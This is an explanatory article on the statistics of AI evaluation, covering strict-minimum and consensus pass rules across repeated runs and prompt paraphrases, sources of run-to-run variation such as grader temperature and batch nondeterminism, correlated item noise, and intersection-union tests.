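# Requiring every run or every paraphrase to pass: strict-minimum and consensus rules in AI evaluation

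## What are strict-minimum and consensus rules?

Under a strict-minimum rule, an evaluator repeats an evaluation and certifies a claim about an AI system only if the lowest result passes. For example, if the claim is that a model scores at least 80 on a test, and the evaluator gives the test five times, all five scores must reach 80. A consensus rule requires fewer passes, such as three or four out of five. The general form is the m-of-k rule, which requires at least m passes among k results, and the strict minimum is the case m = k. An evaluator can instead combine the data from all the runs in one statistical test, called a pooled test.

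A run is one complete execution of an evaluation on a fixed set of items (the questions or tasks in the test), and it yields one score. A re-roll repeats a run with no deliberate change to the model, prompt, items, settings or grader. The grader marks the answers and can be a script, a person or another model. A paraphrase is a rewording of the prompt meant to keep its meaning. The threshold is the value a score must reach.

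Strict-minimum and consensus rules guard against lucky runs. A model whose true average is 78 will sometimes score 81, and an evaluator who sees only that run will certify a false claim about its average, which is a false positive. Power is the probability that the evaluator certifies a true claim. A rule that makes certification harder generally lowers both the false-positive rate and power.

### The Japan AISI grader

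Japan AISI, the country's AI Safety Institute, released aisev, an open-source tool for safety evaluations, in September 2025. It uses a language model as its grader. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined the code and found that it calls the grader without setting a temperature or a random seed. Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one) is. At 0 the model should always choose the most likely token, and higher values give less likely tokens a better chance. A seed makes the same random draws repeat in the next run. Since the code didn't set the temperature, the provider silently applied its default of 1.0.

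Tamba graded the same items in 20 identical runs. Verdicts on items near the line between pass and fail flipped between runs. For the least stable items, disagreement reached about 50%, the level expected if pass or fail were chosen at random with equal probability.

In Tamba's tests, setting the temperature to 0 made verdicts flip less often between runs, but grading was still not deterministic, contrary to what many evaluators assume. Over 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations, one or two of seven borderline items still received different verdicts from run to run, even when Tamba forced the grader to pick the most likely token every time. Seven items is a very small sample, and borderline items are the worst case, so these numbers don't give a general flip rate. They do show that a single pass/fail verdict, which may decide whether a developer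 deploys a system, can depend on chance.

The setting is also disappearing. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer offer it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 rejects requests at temperature 0, and the gpt-5 models that *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) tested as homework graders accept no temperature below 1.

### Five runs against a threshold of 80

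Suppose the threshold is 80 and five re-rolls of a 100-item test give 84, 82, 79, 83 and 85. The mean is 82.6 and four of the five runs pass.

The pooled test uses the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the mean of several independent runs, it equals the standard deviation of the runs divided by the square root of their number. The standard deviation here is about 2.30 points, so the standard error is 2.30/√5, or about 1.03. To get a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, the evaluator subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the mean. With only five runs and roughly bell-shaped noise, the multiple is 2.13 (from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom), and the bound is 82.6 − 2.13 × 1.03 ≈ 80.4. This method puts the bound above the true mean only 5% of the time.

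| Rule | Value it depends on | Certify? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 80 | 82.6 | Yes |
| Majority (3 of 5) | 4 passes | Yes |
| 4 of 5 | 4 passes | Yes |
| Pooled test for run noise | lower bound about 80.4 | Yes |
| Strict minimum (5 of 5) | lowest score 79 | No |

Whether the strict minimum gets this case wrong depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is about the model's average score, the 79 is an ordinary fluctuation, about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, and blocking certification over it looks like a mistake. If the claim is that the model scores at least 80 in every run, the 79 refutes it, whatever the average.

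### Where the variation comes from

Token sampling is the most familiar source of variation between runs. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, which the temperature setting makes more or less even. One different token early in an answer can change everything after it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how consistently four models refuse harmful requests, using 876 prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.0.

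Sampling cannot account for the 5.1% at temperature 0. Rounding is part of the cause. Floating-point numbers keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay from Thinking Machines Lab, rejects the popular claim that this order varies because the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish unpredictably. In its test, one matrix multiplication was repeated a thousand times on a GPU with the same data, and the results were identical to the last bit.

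A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control. The server's low-level routines, called kernels, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same request gets slightly different rounding errors. When the top two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, that difference is enough to swap their order.

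Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, served a model with 4 billion parameters on one GPU at temperature 0 with a fixed seed and graded its answers to 3,380 items from five benchmarks. Restarting the unchanged server altered 24.56% of the generated texts but only 1.38% of the right-or-wrong outcomes. Sending the same requests in a different order raised the two figures to 29.00% and 1.72%. Rane then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, and every restart and reordering reproduced the same text on all items. The switch reduced speed by about 4%. Rane tested only one small model on one machine, but it is hard to explain why the differences disappeared completely unless batching caused them. Fixing the seed did not prevent them because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, seeding controls sampling randomness, while removing numerical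 variation requires deterministic kernels and batch-invariant serving.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, observes that temperature 0 follows a single path through the model's distribution over answers without narrowing that distribution. Five identical runs at temperature 0 therefore amount to one observation.

Results for agents, which act on websites or other software over many steps, can also vary because their environment changes. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) re-ran web agents at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and 12.1 to 14.3% of tasks changed outcome in the three full comparisons. Those figures include the effects of changes in the environment, such as a web page that changed between runs.

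Re-running a prompt can't show how much its wording affects the result, because the wording stays the same. Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which accuracy varied by 76 points depending only on formatting. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), perturbing the inputs changed a small Llama model's scores about 58 times as much as re-running it did. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. When Messing had three judge models classify 141 safety items under five prompt variants, wording accounted for only about 4% of the variance.

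The grader mattered far more there. Disagreement among the three judges over individual items made up 43.9% of the variance, nearly all of it from the few cases where it was debatable whether a response was safe. A single judge also varies from one grading to the next. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation per response rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, though the ranking of the responses barely suffered. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, five gradings of unchanged homework gave 15 of 23 students the same total every time with gpt-4.1, which allows temperature 0, but only 3 of 23 with gpt-5. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges choosing the safer of two responses changed their votes even at temperature 0, and suggests that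 when tiny numerical noise can flip a vote, the two responses may simply be about equally safe.

Two models trained by the same recipe from different random seeds end up with different weights, and evaluating one again gives no information about the other. A claim about a training method therefore needs several training runs. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026), a study of agents that learn to play procedurally generated games, takes three evaluation draws from each training run but never combines them as independent tests, because all three share the same weights.

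The remaining source of error is the choice of items. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a coding benchmark with 200 items. Those items are only a sample of the problems that could have been chosen, and a different 200 would give a slightly different ranking of the models. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 overview of the US standards agency's publication AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The difference is large in the five-run example. If the 100 items are a random draw from a larger pool, that draw adds about 3 points of standard error, against 1 point from run noise, and the lower bound drops from 80.4 to about 77. The evaluator can still certify that the model averages at least 80 on this test, but not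 on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the runs does not remove this item noise, because every run uses the same items. Adding items reduces it, but does not correct for a single unlucky choice of prompt or judge, which is Messing's main complaint about ordinary confidence intervals.

### Bare thresholds and confidence bounds

The rule "every run must pass" requires a definition of passing for a single run. With a bare threshold, a run passes if its observed score is at least 80, regardless of the uncertainty in that score. With a confidence-bound threshold, the lower confidence bound of the run's score must reach 80, so each run is judged by a statistical test.

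The two kinds of threshold can give opposite results on the same data. The best of the five runs got 85 of 100 items correct. Its standard error, including the variation from which items were sampled, is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or about 3.6 points, and its one-sided 95% lower bound is about 79. None of the five runs therefore passes a confidence-bound threshold, and the model would fail even a rule that required only one pass in five. Four of the runs pass a bare threshold. An evaluator who reports a strict-minimum rule without naming the kind of threshold omits most of what determines how strict the rule is. Official guidance leans toward confidence bounds. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, the draft NIST AI 800-2 recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and not treat benchmark scores as absolute.

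### Items or total scores

The evaluator must also choose whether to apply the strict minimum to each run's total score, as in the table, or to each item, in which case an item counts as solved only if the model solves it in every run. In the example, the lowest total is 79, but the number of items solved in all five runs could be anywhere from 13 to 79. It would be 13 if the 87 wrong answers across the runs all fell on different items, and 79 if they all fell within the same 21 items.

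A total score can barely change even when many individual answers do. Among other changes, Rane tested a lower-precision format for the model's working memory (an FP8 KV cache). Compared with one of the reference runs, 63 answers went from wrong to right and 61 went from right to wrong. The total changed by two items out of 3,380, so a rule based on totals would treat the runs as practically equal, but an item-level strict minimum would give no credit for the 61 items that went from right to wrong.

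The appropriate level usually depends on the claim. "It scores above 80" is about a total, while "it refuses this request" is about a single item, where one failure in five runs may be what the evaluator is looking for. Some benchmarks build an all-must-pass rule into the grading of each submission. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific research problems, a submission passes only if every relevant node of the rubric passes, so the verdict can change if the judge rates a single node differently the next time. To measure how often that happens, *Into the Unknown* had two judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each grade the same 52 submissions four times, and counted how often all four gradings agreed on each node rating, each pass decision and the overall grade.

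## How far do repeated runs reduce false positives?

If a model passes each run with probability q and the runs are independent, it passes all k runs with probability q^k. A model with a 50% chance of reaching 80 in one run has only a 1 in 32 chance of reaching it in all five (0.5⁵ = 1/32).

### Independent runs

q depends on how far the model's true average is from the threshold, measured in standard errors of a single run's score. If the noise is roughly bell-shaped and the threshold is 80 with no added margin, a model whose true average is exactly 80 passes half of its runs. The claim "it averages above 80" is then false, and this is the hardest false claim to catch, because a model with a lower average has a smaller q.

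| True average | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| Half a standard error below | 31% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| One standard error below | 16% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

Requiring every run to pass reduces false positives least for models closest to the threshold, where wrongly passing a model is the smallest mistake. Going from one run to five divides the false-positive rate by 16 for a model at the threshold and by nearly 1,600 for a model one standard error below it.

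Scores in real evaluations vary enough between runs for this to matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 real bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results) and two temperature settings, running each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The share of tasks solved had a standard deviation between runs of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results still varied at temperature 0. In one example at that setting, two runs began with the same 93 tokens and then diverged. One searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

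In 11 of the 12 combinations, the ten scores were consistent with a bell curve, which makes the formula easy to apply, though ten scores are too few to detect a moderate departure from that shape. The model Devstral-2, in the simpler of the two scaffolds and at its recommended temperature, solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Suppose an evaluator wants to certify that it averages at least 64% on these 500 tasks. If 63.5% is the true average, the claim is false, but a single run would certify it about 32% of the time (q ≈ 0.32). Requiring all three of three runs to pass would reduce that to 3.4%, and requiring all five of five would reduce it to 0.4%.

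With a confidence-bound threshold, each run is a statistical test that a model at the threshold passes with probability α, usually 5%. The probability of passing all k independent runs is then α^k, or 0.0125% for three runs and about one in 3.2 million for five. The traditional demand for two successful trials of a new drug rests partly on the same multiplication. Few evaluators need a rate that low. A bare threshold amounts to a test with α = 50%, so requiring five passes is already stricter than a conventional 5% test, if the runs really are independent. Five such runs would hold the overall rate to about 5% even if each had an α of 55%, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

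### Runs that share the same items

Re-rolls often lack the independence that the formula requires, because they all use the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes a model that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and never changes an answer. Every re-roll gives a score of 50, but another 100 questions from the same source would typically move the score by about 5 points.

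For a less extreme case, suppose half of the variance in a run's score comes from the choice of items and half from the run itself. Scores from two runs on the same items then have a correlation of 0.5. A model whose average over all possible items is exactly at the threshold passes all k runs with probability 1/(k+1). At k = 5 that is 16.7%, compared with 3.1% for independent runs.

Each score is the true average plus an item error shared by all the runs and a run error of its own. If the true average is at the threshold and the two kinds of error have equal variance, all k runs pass with probability 1/(k+1). A run passes when its run error is larger than minus the item error. Because the bell curve is symmetric and the variances are equal, minus the item error has the same distribution as each run error. The k run errors and minus the item error are therefore k + 1 independent numbers from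 one distribution, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. All the runs pass exactly when minus the item error is the smallest.

An evaluator needs 19 such runs to reduce the false-positive rate to 5%, and 31 to match the rate from five independent runs.

A general formula covers other correlations. Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex of a simplex*, needed it for a problem about polynomials and credit it to Steck. The probability that k equally correlated, normally distributed scores all exceed their mean is the average value of Φ(Z√(ρ/(1−ρ)))^k, where ρ is the correlation, Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(z) is the probability that such a variable is at most z. At ρ = 0.5 the square root equals 1 and Φ(Z) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average k-th power of such a number is 1/(k+1),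 which agrees with the ranking argument. Evaluating the formula for a model at the threshold gives:

| Correlation between runs | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 50% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 0.67 | 50% | 30% | 23% |
| 1 (identical) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Pinasco and colleagues also show that for large k the false-positive rate shrinks roughly like k^(1−1/ρ), apart from logarithmic factors. At a correlation of ρ = 2/3, it shrinks like 1/√k, so the evaluator must quadruple the number of runs to halve it, whereas one more run is enough when runs are independent.

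Correlation between runs also makes models further below the threshold more likely to pass. At a correlation of 0.5, a model one standard error below the threshold passes all five runs about 1.5% of the time, roughly 150 times the 0.01% in the table for independent runs.

Adding runs never raises the false-positive rate, however correlated the runs are, because five runs can't all pass more often than the first one passes. Five confidence-bound tests at 5% therefore have a joint rate of at most 5%, provided that each bound allows for item noise. At a correlation of 0.5, the joint rate is about 0.16%, which is still low but about 5,000 times the rate for independent runs, one in 3.2 million.

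Besides shared items, system-level optimisations or stored state could correlate a model's runs, according to a post on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed. If a server returned a saved answer to a repeated request, five runs would provide no more evidence than one.

### When item noise matters

When a claim is only about a fixed set of tasks, such as "the model averages at least 64% on these 500 tasks", the choice of tasks adds no error. A false pass can then come only from random variation between runs. These errors are independent unless something else links the runs, so if each run has probability q of falsely passing, all k runs falsely pass with probability q^k.

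Suppose the claim about Devstral-2 is instead that "it solves at least 64% of tasks like these", and its true rate on such tasks is 63.5%. The standard error of one run's score, including the draw of 500 tasks, is √(0.635 × 0.365/500), or about 2.15 points. Run noise alone has a standard error of 1.1 points. Because variances add, item noise accounts for √(2.15² − 1.1²), or about 1.85 points, and the correlation between runs is about 0.74. The false claim now passes 41% of the time with one run and about 19% of the time when all five must pass, compared with 0.4% for five runs when the claim was about the fixed set.

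Wang thinks evaluators rarely want claims about a fixed set of questions. The paper's exceptions include a driving theory test with published questions and a list of important open problems, where the goal is to solve those particular problems. Otherwise the questions are meant to measure an ability, and the evaluator has to allow for item noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on run noise alone.

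*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives how much of the noise the runs share. Let v be the variance across items of a given agent's probability of success, and let w be the average variance of a single attempt at a fixed item. With M items and N runs, the overall average has variance v/M + w/(NM), so more runs shrink only the second term. Each individual run has variance (v + w)/M, of which any two runs share v/M, so their correlation is v/(v + w).

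Their simulated example has 20 items with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct calculation gives 7.3 points, about 2.9 times as large. The correct calculation still assumes that the items are a random sample of the tasks the claim is about. If a benchmark contains too many easy tasks, repeating them won't correct the imbalance.

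### How much noise re-rolls share in practice

In measurement science, the ratio v/(v + w) is called the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) estimated it for search agents and other models on two benchmarks, generally with 64 attempts per question. On a sample of 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, the ratio ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across models. On GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. So 0.5 is a realistic value. A model at the threshold would pass all five runs about 10% of the time if the ratio were 0.30, and about 28% of the time if it were 0.77.

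Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high intraclass correlation as desirable because it means that the agent behaves consistently. On GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o with search had an intraclass correlation of 0.30 and solved 6.6% of the questions, while GPT-5 with search had one of 0.63 and solved 44.2%. But when an evaluator uses repeated runs on the same questions to support a claim about new questions, each extra run adds less if the agent is more consistent.

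Wang's model of question difficulty also gives 0.5. It assumes that an AI model's success rates on individual questions follow a Beta(p, 1−p) distribution, where p is its overall accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, so the AI model gets most questions right almost always or almost never. The variance between questions is p(1−p)/2, which is half of the total variance, p(1−p), whatever the accuracy. Wang reports that this distribution fits real results well, but that the U shape tends to be more pronounced for better models, so their runs would share more than half of the variance.

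Wang's main finding, from comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that prediction noise (answers that change from run to run) is usually larger than data noise (the luck of which questions are in the test). On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half the standard error from prediction noise. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, it was about a sixth as large.

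But these comparisons measure the difference between two models on the same questions. Both models tend to find the same questions hard, so most of the item noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but it does not cancel when an evaluator compares a single score with a fixed threshold. In the results table accompanying *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), a single score on SWE-bench Verified has a total standard error of 2.2 points. The data part, or item noise, is 1.8 points, about two thirds of the variance. For the difference between two models, the total is 1.9 points and the data part is only 0.22, about 1% of the variance. The figures for SWE-bench Pro, a separate set of 731 coding tasks, are similar. According to the table's notes, some benchmarks, including SWE-bench, contain clusters of related questions, and correcting for this would widen the intervals.

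Suppose models A and B are equally good, and an evaluator using a strict-minimum rule certifies that A beats B if A scores higher in all five re-rolls on the SWE-bench Verified tasks. If the re-rolls share 1% of their variance, the false-positive rate is about 3.4%, close to the 3.1% for independent runs. If the evaluator instead compares A's score with a fixed threshold and makes a claim about tasks in general, the false-positive rate for a model at the threshold is about 23%.

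On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that most of the noise was prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lowering the temperature can therefore make repeated scores agree more closely without making the result more trustworthy for new questions.

Averaging repeated runs has the same limit. Indeed gives the width of a confidence interval from k runs, relative to a single run, as √((1 + (k−1)ρ)/k), where ρ is the correlation between runs. This ratio never falls below √ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, five runs narrow the interval by 23%, and an unlimited number would narrow it by only 29%.

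The remedy is to use more items. An evaluator with a large pool can draw a fresh set for every run, which makes the item errors independent, so the chance of a false positive across all k runs is again q^k. Spreading attempts over more items also makes an ordinary average more precise. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, where item variance is five times run variance, 400 attempts give a 68% lower standard error when spread over 100 items (4 each) than over 10 items (40 each).

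### Errors that every run repeats

Some errors recur in every run, so repeating runs doesn't remove them, and using fresh items doesn't remove all of them. Suppose a model's true average is 78, and the grader accepts 15% of its wrong answers as correct. The graded average is then 78 + 0.15 × 22 = 81.3. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, as in the earlier five-run example, the model passes all five runs at a threshold of 80 about 19% of the time. With an accurate grader, it would pass all five about 0.03% of the time.

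Reducing the noise makes this worse. If the evaluator cuts the standard deviation to half a point, the same biased grader certifies the model in about 98% of evaluations, because hardly any run now falls below 80 by chance. The ordinary confidence intervals that Messing criticises also become more misleading as the data grow.

Leaked test items have a similar effect. If 10 of 100 items were in the training data and the model always answers them correctly, a model that gets 78% of unseen items right will average 10 + 0.9 × 78 = 80.2. That score is accurate for those 100 items but overstates the model's ability. Testing on unleaked items would expose this error, but not a biased grader.

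The threshold can also be wrong. If a score of 80 doesn't separate safe systems from unsafe ones, passing five times isn't evidence of safety, however small the noise. Stanford AIMS Lab distinguishes reliability, which is whether a measurement is consistent, from validity, which is whether it measures the right thing. Validity requires reliability, but a measurement can be reliable without being valid, as with a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high.

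### Retrying until the rule passes

The q^k formula describes one attempt at the certificate. If the developer may start again after a failure, a false positive quickly becomes more likely. A model at the threshold passes a given set of five independent runs with probability 1/32. The probability that it passes at least one of ten fresh sets is 1 − (31/32)^10, or about 27%. After 22 attempts, the probability is just over half.

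If a model has an independent 50% chance of passing each run, a developer who restarts the count after every failure needs only 62 runs on average to get five passes in a row. Anyone shown only those five runs will see no failures.

Shared items make retrying even more effective, because an item set that happens to favour the model does so on every attempt. At a correlation of 0.5, ten attempts on the same items raise the chance of a certificate from 17% to about 43%. A retry doesn't have to be an exact repeat. Messing warns that developers can optimise against measurement noise instead of improving real performance, and a developer does this by trying several prompts or judges and submitting the best combination.

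The evaluator can fix the number of attempts in advance, require a record of every run, and make the rule stricter to account for the extra attempts. If a developer gets up to ten attempts and each requires nine independent runs to pass, a model at the threshold has a 1/512 chance of passing each attempt, which keeps its overall false-positive rate near 2%. With eight runs per attempt, the overall rate would be almost 4%, compared with 3.1% for a single five-run attempt.

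## What changes when every paraphrase must pass?

Re-rolls of one prompt all measure the model's true average under that prompt, but each paraphrase has its own true average. A model might average 86 under one wording and 78 under another, and re-running both prompts would only confirm the gap. The claim that a model scores above 80 under every wording is therefore about the lowest of these averages, and a single wording that averages 80 or less makes it false.

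Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, separated the effects of wording and chance. They gave language models true mathematical statements, each in a standard wording and several rewordings, and asked whether each was true. They sampled eight answers to each version at temperature 0.7. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on at least one rewording for 37.5% of the theorems it got right in the standard wording. It failed systematically for 35.4%, with at most two of the eight answers to a rewording correct. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 12.8% and 10.6%, so nearly all these failures came from the wording.

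### The intersection-union test

The same problem arises in quality control. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considers a buyer of upholstery fabric. An industry specification sets nine requirements, including strength, colourfastness and resistance to fire, and the fabric is acceptable only if it meets all of them. Berger tests each requirement separately at level α and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians now call this method an intersection-union test.

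For paraphrases, this method is a strict-minimum rule with a confidence-bound threshold. With 95% bounds, α is 5% for each wording, and the false-positive rate of the whole procedure is also at most 5%, however many wordings there are. The proof takes two steps:

1. If the claim is false, at least one wording has a true average at or below the threshold.
2. The rule certifies the model only if that wording passes its own test, which happens with probability at most α. The probability that all the wordings pass can't be higher.

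The proof does not require the results to be independent. As long as each separate test is valid, the evaluator can use the same items for every wording, even though doing so would invalidate the α^k calculation for re-rolls. If the claim is about similar tasks in general, each bound must still account for item noise.

A correction for the number of tests is necessary when a single pass is enough. An evaluator who tries five wordings and counts any pass as success has up to a 23% chance of a false positive with independent 5% tests (1 − 0.95⁵). *Hypothesis Testing*, a chapter of lecture notes hosted by Purdue University, covers both this case and the one where every test must pass. In a union-intersection test, the null hypothesis (the assumption that the evidence has to overturn) is that every component null is true, so one rejection overturns it. The chapter's example is the ordinary two-sided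 t-test, which looks for a difference in either direction and has to divide the significance level, α, between the two. In an intersection-union test, the null is that at least one component null is true, so all of them must be rejected to overturn it.

The evaluator can also report a p-value, the smallest α at which a test would pass. The p-value for the whole claim is the largest of the p-values for the separate wordings. If the tests for five wordings give 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.01 and 0.03, the p-value for "above 80 under all five" is 0.03.

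### One bad wording among good ones

Berger also proves that the false-positive rate can reach α. In the worst case, the product just fails one requirement and easily meets the others. In an AI evaluation, this means one wording is exactly at the threshold and the rest are far above it. The rest pass almost every time, so the verdict depends on the test of the wording at the threshold.

The table gives false-positive rates for five wordings with one run each, assuming independent, bell-shaped noise.

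| True averages of the five wordings | Bare threshold | 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| All at the threshold | 3.1% | 0.00003% |
| One at the threshold, four one standard error above | 25% | 0.02% |
| Two at the threshold, three far above | 25% | 0.25% |
| One at the threshold, four far above | 50% | 5% |

The first row matches the result for independent re-rolls, α^k. An evaluator who assumes this rate also holds for paraphrases will be badly wrong in the last row. With a bare threshold, the worst-case rate stays at 50% with either five or fifty paraphrases.

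Adding paraphrases lets the evaluator check more wordings, but it doesn't make the measurement of any one wording more reliable, as repeated runs would. Suppose the evaluator can do 25 runs and uses a bare threshold. With one run on each of 25 wordings, a bad wording gets through 50% of the time in the worst case. With five independent runs on each of five wordings, and every run required to pass, that rate falls to 3.1%, but the claim covers only five wordings.

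Despite the very low rates in the upper rows, the confidence-bound rule is, under certain conditions, at least as powerful as any other level-α test in a broad class. Berger shows this using a theorem that Erich Lehmann published in 1952. The conditions hold, for example, when the scores are independent t-statistics. The class contains every non-random rule under which improving some results, and worsening none, can never turn a pass into a fail. When the conditions hold, a rule that certifies more true claims at the same α would have to violate that property or decide some cases at random, and few evaluators would want to defend either.

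When a requirement has both an upper and a lower limit, the test may be conservative, with a false-positive rate below the nominal α of 5%. One example is a requirement that fabric shrink by at most 5% and stretch by at most 2%. A claim that a model's score stays between 78 and 82 under every wording has the same form.

### The dispute in brain imaging

Brain researchers faced the same choice when they asked whether a region responds in all of several tasks. A natural approach is to check whether the smallest test statistic across the tasks is large enough. Karl Friston and colleagues compared this minimum with the values expected under the null hypothesis that the region responds in none of the tasks. Thomas Nichols and colleagues objected that rejecting this null shows only that the region responds in at least one task. To conclude that it responds in all of them, researchers have to reject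 the null that at least one task produces no response.

The choice of null hypothesis makes a large difference to the threshold for each test. Suppose an evaluator has five paraphrases with independent noise and wants a 5% false-positive rate. If the null is that none of the paraphrases is truly above 80, each test can have an α of 55%, as with five independent re-rolls. But if one paraphrase is exactly at 80 and the other four are far above it, then 55% of the time this procedure will falsely certify that all five are above 80. If the null is instead that at least one paraphrase is not above 80, each test needs an α of 5%, and the false-positive rate in the same case is 5%.

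The dispute doesn't arise for re-rolls because all the runs have the same true average. That average is either above the threshold or not, so the two null hypotheses are equivalent. An evaluator may therefore multiply the pass probabilities of independent re-rolls, but not those of paraphrases.

Nichols and colleagues' null is the right one for certification under every wording. The other null is useful when a researcher only wants to know whether an effect exists somewhere, which is easier to test.

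### A test with two conditions in *Mind the Cap*

*Mind the Cap* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) applies an intersection-union test to limits on output length instead of paraphrases. Goyal and Ray had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solve mathematics problems in German, Thai and Swahili, either by reasoning in the original language or by translating the problem into English first. To show that the better strategy depended on the limit, they required reasoning in the original language to be significantly ahead at one limit and significantly behind at another. The p-value for this reversal was the larger of the p-values for the two conditions.

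Their procedure still needed two kinds of correction. Each condition could be met at any of several limits, so they corrected for that search within each condition. Combining the two conditions required no further correction. They then applied a Holm correction, which demands stronger evidence when there are more tests, to a family of six tests that included one reversal test for each language. This was needed because a positive result on any of the six would have counted as a finding.

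None of the three planned reversal tests was significant, but Goyal and Ray found reversals when they explored tighter token limits than those tests covered. At 128 tokens, for example, reasoning in German produced 2.55% correct answers and translating first produced 1.15%, but translating first did better at larger limits. A test of ten paraphrases can likewise miss a failure that occurs only under an eleventh.

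### A fixed list or a sample of wordings

If the claim is about a fixed list, such as the ten prompt templates a product uses, the evaluator can test every member, and the intersection-union test is enough to decide the claim. Most products let users write their own prompts, so no list is complete. If the developer chooses the list, it can also leave out wordings it knows will fail. Drawing wordings at random avoids this, but the evaluator has to decide what to draw from and how many to draw.

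*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for both decisions. The evaluator first defines a space of prompt changes that keep the meaning, which may include changes to the instruction, the labels on multiple-choice answers, the spacing and the worked examples. The evaluator then tests a reference model, preferably a cheap one, on many random prompts from that space. Lior and colleagues used 100. Next, the evaluator compares the average score over all these prompts with the averages over smaller random subsets, and finds the smallest subset size whose average is within 0.01 of the full average with at least 90% probability. The variance has to meet the same requirement. The evaluator then tests the other models with that number of prompts. The number needed differed between models and between benchmarks.

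This method is designed for the mean and variance. As the evaluator adds prompts, the sample average stabilizes, but the sample minimum can only stay the same or fall. Suppose a model's true averages under different wordings are normally distributed with a mean of 84 and a standard deviation of 2. Eleven random wordings are enough to estimate the mean to within one point with 90% probability. About 2.3% of wordings have a true average below 80. Even without measurement error, the model would average at least 80 on all of 11 random wordings about 78% of the time, and on all of 100 only about 10% of the time.

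If every paraphrase must pass, the verdict depends on how many the evaluator tests. With enough wordings, almost any model fails unless its lowest possible score is above the threshold. An evaluator who certifies that a model passes "under every paraphrase" therefore needs to state which paraphrases were tested. If they were a random sample, the evaluator should claim only that most wordings pass, and state the proportion.

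### Paraphrases that change the meaning

Some generated paraphrases change the task. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to write about 5,000 paraphrases of the instructions for 25 tasks, then checked them by hand. They accepted 90% of the paraphrases for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and 84% for the harder BIG-bench Hard. The share accepted ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on how they had prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo. The checkers sometimes disagreed about which paraphrases were valid. When a second person checked 375 of them, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for LMENTRY but only 0.49 for BIG-bench Hard.

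If each paraphrase independently has a 90% chance of being valid, ten unfiltered paraphrases have a 65% chance of including at least one invalid one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). At the BIG-bench Hard rate, the chance is about 82%.

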